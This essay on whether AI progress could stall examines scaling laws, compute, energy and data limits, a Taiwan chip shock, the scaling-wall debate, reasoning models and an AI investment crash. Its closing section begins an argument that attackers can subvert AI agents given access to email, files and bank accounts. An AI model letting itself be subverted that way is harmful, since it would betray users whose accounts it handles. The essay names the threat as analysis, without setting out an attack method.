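Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then measure its error, or loss, on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 25 per cent, the loss for this word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50 per cent, it would be about 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text.

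In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes and found that one formula fitted their losses well. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the size of these losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to training runs.

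*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, put α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. On its estimates, a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text has a reducible loss of 0.157, with 0.082 from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. This is on top of an E of about 1.817.

Suppose the developers now get ten times more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so they can afford a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The size error falls to 0.082 ÷ 3.2^0.348, or 0.055, and the data error to 0.075 ÷ 3.2^0.366, or 0.049. The reducible part is then 0.104, a third lower than before. Each further tenfold increase also removes a third, but a third of a smaller number:

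| Compute | Reducible error | Fall since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | – |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Halving the reducible error takes about 50 times more compute, and halving it again takes another 50 times, or 2,500 times in all. To reduce this error by the same percentage every year, a developer must therefore multiply compute by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. If the developer only added the same number of chips each year, improvement would soon become very slow.

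The first tenfold increase in this example reduces the total loss by less than 3 per cent. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so much of the improvement comes from the hard ones, such as the next step in a proof. A small fall in average loss can therefore accompany a large gain in ability, but we can't calculate the size of that gain from the formula.

The formula is also only a curve fitted to data. Hoffmann's team had estimated β at 0.285, which would mean that ten times more compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible error instead of 34. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses why such estimates are uncertain. The usual procedure runs a computer search from each guess in a grid (4,500 guesses for this formula) and keeps the best fit, but quite different sets of constants can fit almost equally well. Their predictions are similar within the range of the experiments but can differ greatly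 for models a thousand times larger.

### Which inputs could run out

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. The table below gives their central estimates, each of which is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The last column assumes that the largest runs of 2025 used about 10^26 arithmetic operations.

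| Limit | Operations in the largest possible run | Multiple of the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 | 2,000 |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | 9,000 |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 | 20,000 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^31 | 300,000 |

Electricity is the first limit that scaling would reach. A training run at that limit would draw several gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. Rich countries can generate that much, but power plants and grid connections take years to build, and developers want a new data centre within a year or two. Developers can get around part of the problem by burning gas on site or by splitting a training run between distant data centres.

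The supply of chips depends on a few factories. Capacity has been scarcest in advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and in production of the fast memory itself. Manufacturers can expand both, but they have to order equipment long before they know whether demand will last.

Training data could be a tighter limit than the table suggests. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 300 trillion usable tokens of public, human-written text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, used 15 trillion. A training run with a thousand times as much compute as Llama 3's would need about 30 times as much text, or 450 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse the same text several times, add images and video, or have models write new material. Sevilla's team counted some of these options,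 so their data limit is much looser.

Developers could also train for longer, but that soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose the speed of the best available computers doubles every six months. A run that lasts from January to December then does no more work than one that starts in July and lasts six months, and a developer that waits until July can use its machines for something else before then. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast with Sevilla, his colleague Yafah Edelman thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a run, partly because companies need time afterwards to turn a trained model into a product. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because runs were getting longer. Edelman put growth without longer runs at 2.5 to 3 times a year, and expected a slowdown within about two years. Both still thought that a run of 10^29 operations, a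 thousand times the size of those in 2025, was likely by the end of the decade.

The simplest argument that growth in compute must slow around 2030 is financial. If the five largest technology firms' investment doubled every year as a share of American GDP, from 1.3 per cent in 2025, it would pass 10 per cent in 2028 and 40 per cent in 2030, which no economy could manage. Once spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, most further growth in compute has to come from better chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys rises by around 30 per cent a year. Compute growth of 30 per cent a year cuts the reducible error by only about 5 per cent a year, compared with about 25 per cent when compute grows fivefold each year.

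Better training methods could make up some of the difference, since they let developers reach the same loss with less compute. But researchers also need compute to test new methods. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which progress on methods depends on investment in compute. They used it to forecast AI time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, time horizons would take twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimated that AI models would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability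 seven years later than if the past trend continued. Their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute, so the delay could be shorter.

Under these limits, existing data centres would keep running and compute would still increase after 2030, but more slowly. A seven-year delay on a hard milestone would be expensive for companies that had counted on reaching it sooner, but it would still leave more than a decade before 2046 to reach easier ones.

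### If Taiwan stopped making chips

A sudden shock could cut off most of the supply of the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop production there within days, and other manufacturers could quickly replace only a small part of it.

The chips already in data centres would keep working. If one in ten failed each year without replacement, nearly three quarters would still be running after three years. Their owners would have to divide the remaining chips between training new models and serving customers, and would probably cut training more because customers bring in money. Prices would rise, and people would drop the uses they valued least.

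New factories take roughly three to five years to build and bring to full production, though TSMC already makes some AI chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel could convert some of their lines. A loss of Taiwanese production in 2028 might therefore set compute back by three to seven years. A war would also damage the rest of the economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a conflict over Taiwan would reduce world output by about 10 per cent. That loss would slow AI's recovery, but also the recovery of everything AI competes with. To cause a lasting decline in AI, the shock would have to last much longer than it takes to rebuild the factories elsewhere.

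### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion wasn't reliably better at certain tasks, such as programming. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, took the report as confirmation. He has long argued that models trained to predict text will keep making things up and reasoning unreliably, however large they get.

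Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling were harder to dismiss because he had helped build AlexNet and had been OpenAI's chief scientist during its largest scaling efforts. In December 2024 he said that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on. A year later he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research". He doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform what models could do.

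In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, who had led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that size had become a poor guide to ability. Small models often beat much larger ones, and scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict performance on real tasks. Scores from Epoch AI support her point about size. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters, scored 112. Llama 3-8B, released seven months later with less than a twentieth as many parameters, scored 116. But Llama 3-8B was trained on several times more text than Falcon, and the Chinchilla law implies that a smaller model can do better if it is trained on much more data. So her examples are better evidence against building ever larger models than against using more compute.

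OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 138. That was 11 points more than GPT-4 had scored just under two years earlier, almost exactly the average gain of 6 points a year for models of its kind. So the large model that started the talk of a wall had kept to the existing trend. It looked disappointing partly because OpenAI's o1, a different kind of model released two months earlier, had already scored 143.

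### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Two further methods produced that gain. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model that already predicts text well attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programs. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The second method is to let the model reason for longer, which can improve the answer but takes more compute because the model produces more tokens.

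Since the first of these reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate. On that trend, the best model of November 2026 should have scored about 167, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored about 20 points apart. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

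METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the models available in November 2026, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

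Forecasters have also been too cautious about mathematics. In the 2025 podcast, one of the two Epoch AI researchers said it wouldn't be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, within five years. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

This is strong evidence that there was no general wall in 2024 or 2025, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Naam's figures imply that the models could reliably handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison slightly understates what the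 models can do, because real work includes vague requests and some tasks that nobody could complete. But customers pay for AI to do real work, so a large gap matters a good deal for how much AI changes the economy.

The gap fits the main weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that it needs answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An Epoch AI article on acceleration describes one measure, WeirdML V2, on which progress didn't speed up when reasoning models arrived. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has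 not focused on.

Reinforcement learning may also run into a limit on compute. It began as a small part of total training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. If it used 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, they could multiply it by 100 before the two were equal. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. The blogger nostalgebraist found a pattern that fits such a one-time gain in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains both increases, progress could fall back towards the older rate once reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute.

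Longer reasoning also has a limit, because every answer costs money. If a model does an hour of human work for $10 and an eight-hour task for $80, it is equally good value on both. If the eight-hour task costs $400, the model costs $50 per hour of human work, and many employers could hire a person for less. Some critics think AI is heading that way, but Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. The test is whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If it doesn't, the gains don't come just from spending more on each answer.

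### The return of pretraining

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's previously secret record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted rival developers to use loss as a shared measure when setting safety limits, but the record is also direct evidence on whether scaling has hit a wall. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code.

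The sceptics were largely right about OpenAI's pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, although the larger GPT-4.5 scored better. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and longer reasoning.

Then the loss began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

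The cause of this is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the improvement was a burst of catching up and might not continue. Even so, the fall from 2022 to late 2026 averaged about twice the earlier rate, so catching up doesn't account for all of the improvement.

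The measurement may also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make early and late models hard to compare. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a partial check. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures"), METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. Anthropic's curve had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, which supports gw's account of a problem specific to OpenAI.

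METR sees no jump in the capability indexes when the loss began to fall faster. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra reasoning, which loss doesn't measure. Because OpenAI plotted loss against release dates, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would test the scaling law much better.

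Pretraining was still producing large gains in late 2026, so anyone who expects a stall soon has to argue mainly from limits on inputs.

### If progress stopped tomorrow

AI progress could still stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an OECD scenario in which progress stops after 2025. The possible causes are diminishing returns, limited compute, falling investment and a lack of new ideas. In this scenario, AI in 2030 quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs a lot of supervision. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers this scenario plausible. A stall beginning in December 2026 would leave AI more capable than that, since the best models already complete some tasks that take people several days.

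If no model ever got better than today's best, people could still use the existing ones to write and check software, translate, search documents and prove theorems. The models' knowledge would slowly go out of date, so developers would have to give them search tools or train replacements of the same quality every few years. Unlike the makers of expert systems, they wouldn't have to write new rules by hand.

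The same abilities would also get cheaper. GPT-4.5 was one of the most expensive models OpenAI ever sold. Just over five months after its release, OpenAI gave away gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, which scored within a point of GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. Prices would keep falling that fast only with further research into efficiency, which could continue even if the best models stopped improving. If that research stopped too, better chips alone could cut costs about fourteenfold in ten years, assuming the 30 per cent annual improvement continued. A task that costs $50 today would then cost less than $4, and companies could afford to use AI for many jobs where it doesn't pay now.

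A freeze would have some advantages for users. Companies would no longer have a reason to put off reorganising their work in the expectation of a much better model next year. Developers could also switch chips from training to serving customers.

A plateau differs from fading because a technology's effects can keep growing after its performance stops improving. Jet airliners fly no faster today than they did around 1960, but passenger numbers have grown from about 100 million a year to more than 4 billion, largely because flying became cheaper and safer.

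It is less clear whether AI frozen at its 2026 level would avoid the footnote outcome. Adding 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity for 20 years would raise output per hour by about 13 per cent. AI could do that by saving roughly a quarter of the time on half of all work. Employees who use it now save only about 2 per cent of their time on average. Today's models could probably save much more than that in programming, customer service and office paperwork, but it's doubtful that they could save a quarter of the time across half the economy while they still need checking every few minutes. The total might fall between the two cut-offs, at 0.3 to 0.6 points a year. A permanent stall could therefore lead to the footnote outcome, but only if adoption were also weak.

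### Would a new method arrive by 2046?

The stall would also have to last. Neural networks took about 25 years to gain wide acceptance, and a similar delay starting in 2027 would run past 2046. But progress has been much faster since AlexNet in 2012. Two major new methods have appeared in the 14 years since then: the design behind today's language models in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024.

The chance of an important new method arriving within 20 years depends heavily on which period is used to estimate how often such methods appear. In a rough calculation, if they arrive at random, once every 25 years on average, the chance of getting at least one is about 55 per cent. At one every seven years, it is about 94 per cent. The higher rate comes from a period when money and compute were growing very quickly, and a stall would probably reduce both. But the field now has far more researchers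 and computers than in the 1980s, and the researchers have AI to help them. About 80 per cent seems a reasonable guess.

Even Sutskever's doubts about scaling were about how long the next advance would take. He guessed in late 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, although his company benefits if investors believe him. A new method would probably have to arrive by the late 2030s to make a difference by 2046, because firms would need years to put it to use.

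## What a financial crash would change

Progress could stop if people became unwilling to fund scaling, even while extra compute was still producing better models. About three in four earlier booms that needed heavy construction ended in a bust.

### How an investment boom breaks

A company that builds a network has to pay for it before customers can use it. It can cover the early costs from the profits of its other businesses, but once its plans outgrow those profits, it has to borrow or sell shares. Construction then depends on how much revenue lenders and investors expect several years later.

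A crash often starts when a large company misses a sales target. Its revenue may still be growing quickly, but lenders had counted on more, so they ask for higher interest. On an $8 billion loan for a data centre, a rise from 6 to 9 per cent adds $240 million a year in interest. Some planned centres would no longer pay for themselves, so their owners cancel them. The chipmakers and builders that expected the orders then lose revenue, and lenders become more cautious about the whole industry. Companies that have to replace old loans at this stage can go bankrupt even if they have plenty of customers.

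According to the economics site EconoFact, American railroads in the 19th century borrowed heavily to build new lines until they had more bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, causing one of New York's biggest banks to fail, and the financial panic of 1873 followed.

### British railways and American fibre

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s began with good evidence that railways could be profitable. The early Liverpool and Manchester line had paid dividends of almost 10 per cent a year, when government bonds paid about 3. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and August 1845. Investors usually put down only a tenth of a share's price, and the company could "call" for the rest when it started building. Someone with £100 could therefore sign up for £1,000 of shares and owe £900 over the next few years. In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised companies to raise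 about £130 million, more than a fifth of a year's national output.

The calls came as borrowing was becoming more expensive. Poor harvests forced Britain to pay for imported grain in gold, and the Bank of England raised its lending rate from 2.5 per cent in 1845 to 8 per cent in October 1847. Shareholders sold their good shares to meet the calls on others, which pushed prices down further. Construction kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices peaked, because companies had already signed the contracts.

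The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s relied on a false claim by people at WorldCom, which ran much of the internet's long-distance network, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one glass fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. The price of capacity fell by around 90 per cent, and companies that had borrowed to build could not repay their debts. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on its network, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million.

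| | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About £44 million in 1847, the peak year, or 7% of GDP | More than $500 billion from 1996 to 2001, or about 1% of GDP a year |
| Fall in share prices | About two thirds, 1845–1850 | 86% for communications technology shares, 2000–2002 |
| Share completed | About two thirds of the 9,500 miles authorised | Most of the main routes, but only about 5% of the fibre or less was in use around 2002 |
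| Later use | Passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870 | Broadband, video streaming and cloud computing filled much of the spare capacity |

People kept using both technologies during the crash. American online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, while internet shares collapsed. Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up with the telecoms networks, although many of the companies that built them did not survive.

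### AI's spending, debts and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). That is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, though some of the money is for projects abroad or unrelated to AI. Railways took a much larger share of Britain's GDP in 1847. Until recently these companies could easily pay for their own construction. In 2023 capital spending used 40 per cent of the cash that the largest cloud companies earned from their operations, and the bond investor PIMCO expects it to use about 94 per cent in 2026 and 2027. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the latest 12 months. The four companies and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total.

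Much of what they owe doesn't appear as debt. A cloud company may sign a long contract to use a data centre that somebody else will build. The builder borrows against the promised payments, but under American accounting rules the cloud company doesn't record the lease until it starts using the building. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one such project, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owned 80 per cent of it, which kept the debt off Meta's accounts. The European Central Bank (ECB) put commitments of this general kind at more than $4 trillion for eight companies, and the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion for seven. Their methods differed, but either total is several times what the four big spenders will invest this year.

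Some of the revenue is also circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. In a crash, the chipmaker would lose the sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

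The two leading developers are in quite different positions:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Almost $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest operating loss | $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 | $10.9 billion in the third quarter |
| Promised spending on compute | $630–895 billion, depending on the count | About $1.4 trillion over eight years |
| Company value | About $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

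Anthropic's filing for its share offering shows a first-half loss of about $80 billion, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that most of it came from notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. In the second quarter, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, whereas in late 2025 its compute had cost more than its revenue.

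Anthropic's spending commitments are the bigger risk. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for compute, and Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a later count that Global Rift cites reaches $895 billion. About half of that is due by 2030, or around $110 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by more than 60 per cent to cover these contracts alone. Anthropic could manage that in two more quarters like the last one, when revenue rose by about 45 per cent, but growth is slowing from about 150 per cent the quarter before. The contracts also last for years, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

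OpenAI depends much more on new money from investors. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue almost tripled in a year and that it has put off any share listing until 2027. But its operating loss was still larger than its revenue. In October, OpenAI reported revenue equivalent to about $50 billion a year. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), that was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

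Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. They include some of the main suppliers of AI chips and compute, so some of this money will probably return to them as payment. The shares rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. Investors were evidently still willing to finance AI on a huge scale, even during a sell-off.

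### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell over several weeks. In mid-October, investors sold technology shares because they were worried about debt. On 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large companies fell 4.4 per cent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia fell 9 per cent during the day and its rival AMD 15 per cent. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) adds that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS thought construction pauses could endanger about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity that companies expected to add in the United States in 2028.

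The week of Anthropic's listing was worse. The Nasdaq fell 10 per cent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, even though Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia's shares lost 23 per cent that week, partly because its chief executive had resigned over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him the following Monday, and the shares recovered some of their losses. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) describes another fall on 4 December, when investors again asked whether AI revenue could cover the cost of construction. The Nasdaq ended that day about an eighth below its October record.

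So far this decline is mild compared with the median fall of 58 per cent in earlier busts, but several parts of the usual sequence are already visible. Companies have borrowed heavily, OpenAI has fallen short of a figure it gave investors, and borrowing has become more expensive. Even the US government is paying nearly 5 per cent to borrow for ten years. The main part missing is cancelled orders. Nvidia's sales were still growing fast in November, although Croucher reports that the company now intends to be more selective about helping its customers pay for data centres.

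### What the 143 per cent figure leaves out

The best evidence against a crash is Warren and Gildea's estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. But if that cost is 100 today, revenue would have to rise from 143 to about 385 in two years to cover the centres that companies have already committed to. That requires growth of 64 per cent a year. If revenue grew by 40 per cent a year instead, it would nearly double to 280 but cover only 73 per cent of the cost.

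They might avoid this by building less, since companies can still cut undelivered chip orders, as Warren and Gildea point out. Cutting orders would protect the buyers but pass the loss on to the chipmakers.

The ratio also depends on how long chips last. Suppose chips account for 60 of the 100 in yearly costs if they last six years. If they last only four, the chip cost rises to 90 and the ratio falls to 110 per cent. If they last three, the chip cost rises to 120, the ratio falls to 89 per cent, and the existing centres lose money.

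A third problem is that infrastructure revenue presumably includes what AI developers pay cloud companies for compute, and developers pay partly with investors' money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers. If investors stopped covering the shortfall, some of the revenue behind the 143 per cent figure would disappear. That figure is also an average, so it is a poor guide to weaker firms, such as those that borrowed heavily to rent out chips.

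### If training budgets fell by 80 per cent

Suppose investors lose confidence in 2028 and developers cut their training budgets by 80 per cent. Owners would still have reason to run the chips they already have, because running a chip costs much less than buying one. As a rough example, a chip and its share of the building and network might cost $48,000 and last six years, which comes to $8,000 a year. Electricity costs about $1,000 a year if the chip draws 1.5 kilowatts all the time, and repairs and staff cost perhaps another $1,000. The chip must therefore earn $10,000 a year to justify buying it, but once it is installed, it is worth running for anything over $2,000. If the owner goes bankrupt, whoever buys the chip cheaply will make the same calculation, as the buyers of Global Crossing's cables did.

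Chips would therefore keep serving customers unless prices fell by more than 80 per cent. Customers might even get more compute than before. If rents halved after the crash, a developer with a fifth of its old training budget could afford two fifths of its old training compute. If training and serving had each used half of all chips, developers could then use the chips freed from training to give customers 60 per cent more compute.

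Users might not pay less, though. OpenAI is losing money, so investors now pay for part of what its users receive. Without that money, it would have to raise prices, show more advertising or limit free use, and some casual users would leave. A recession would also cut many customers' budgets. But companies that already save money with AI would have little reason to stop using it.

A crash would slow the development of new models much more. Developers would run fewer experiments and put off their largest training runs, and chipmakers would delay new factories. If training budgets stayed at their reduced level and chips improved by 30 per cent a year, training compute would take about three and a half years to return to its pre-crash level, or six years if rents had not fallen. The delay is longer when compared with what would have happened without a crash. If training compute would otherwise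 have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year until 2030 and by 30 per cent a year after that, developers would end up eight to eleven years behind.

A delay of a decade would matter a great deal by 2046, but it would happen only if training budgets stayed low permanently. They probably wouldn't, because the surviving developers would have paying customers and fewer rivals, and would want better models to win more business. If budgets recovered by 20 per cent a year and chips kept improving, compute would return to its pre-crash level in two to four years.

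### Do short-lived chips make AI different?

Railways and fibre were still there when demand caught up. Many railway tunnels and embankments from the 1840s are in use today, and glass fibre lasts for decades. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so critics argue that a crash would leave far less behind. In the example above, with chips improving by 30 per cent a year, after about six years buying and running a new chip would cost less than powering and repairing the old ones that do the same work. Tully reports that processors and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so only about a fifth of the money goes into buildings and other parts that last.

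The objection is right about investors. A railway company could wait ten years for passengers, but an AI chip loses most of its value in that time even if it sits idle. AI construction is therefore a riskier investment than railways or fibre, and the industry has less time to find customers.

It is weaker as an argument that AI would fade, because the chips also get cheaper to replace. If computing power per dollar grows 30 per cent a year, a dollar buys about 4.8 times as much after six years. Replacing the full capacity of $1 trillion worth of AI chips six years later would then cost around $210 billion, or $35 billion a year over those six years. Anthropic and OpenAI already have combined annualised revenue of about $108 billion. Chips would improve more slowly if a crash cut chipmakers' research, but even at 15 per cent a year the replacements would cost less than half as much as the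 originals.

Models and methods don't wear out. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and even a very large one fits on a few ordinary disks. If its developer went bankrupt, creditors could sell the file to a company that would keep running it. Anyone can keep using the open models that developers have already published. Researchers would still know how to train reasoning models, and the next developer could skip many of its predecessors' failed experiments. Some knowledge would be lost when teams broke up, particularly if companies had kept it secret, but engineers who lost their jobs in the dot-com crash mostly took their skills to other firms.

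This reply has limits, since a model is useless without chips to run it and its knowledge goes out of date. But it does mean AI could restart close to where it stopped, with newer and cheaper machines.

American nuclear power is the most worrying precedent for a crash with lasting effects. Utilities kept their old reactors but stopped ordering new ones. AI could follow the same pattern if companies kept selling old models and nobody paid to develop better ones. But new reactors kept getting more expensive, while a training run of a given size gets cheaper every year. Better chips alone would cut the cost of a $1 billion run to about $200 million in six years. A single company or government with that much to spend could then start again.

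## The argument that AI systems cannot be secured

After a stall or a crash, people could still use the models that already exist. Some security researchers worry about a different problem, in which AI keeps improving and investors keep paying, but nobody can safely trust it with anything important. The argument has five steps:

1. AI is useful in proportion to the access people give it, for example to email, files and bank accounts.
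2. Attackers can subvert AI systems that have access.
3. Defenders cannot close the weakness that makes this possible.
4. Losses from attacks therefore outgrow the benefits.
5. Users withdraw, by giving AI much less access or by giving it up.

If all five claims are true, AI could fade even though the technology works. The first three are mostly technical, and by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about them. The last two depend on how people and companies respond to losses. Criminals also use AI to break into ordinary software, but that is a separate problem because it would exist even if no company gave an AI agent access to its systems.

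### How much of AI's usefulness depends on access

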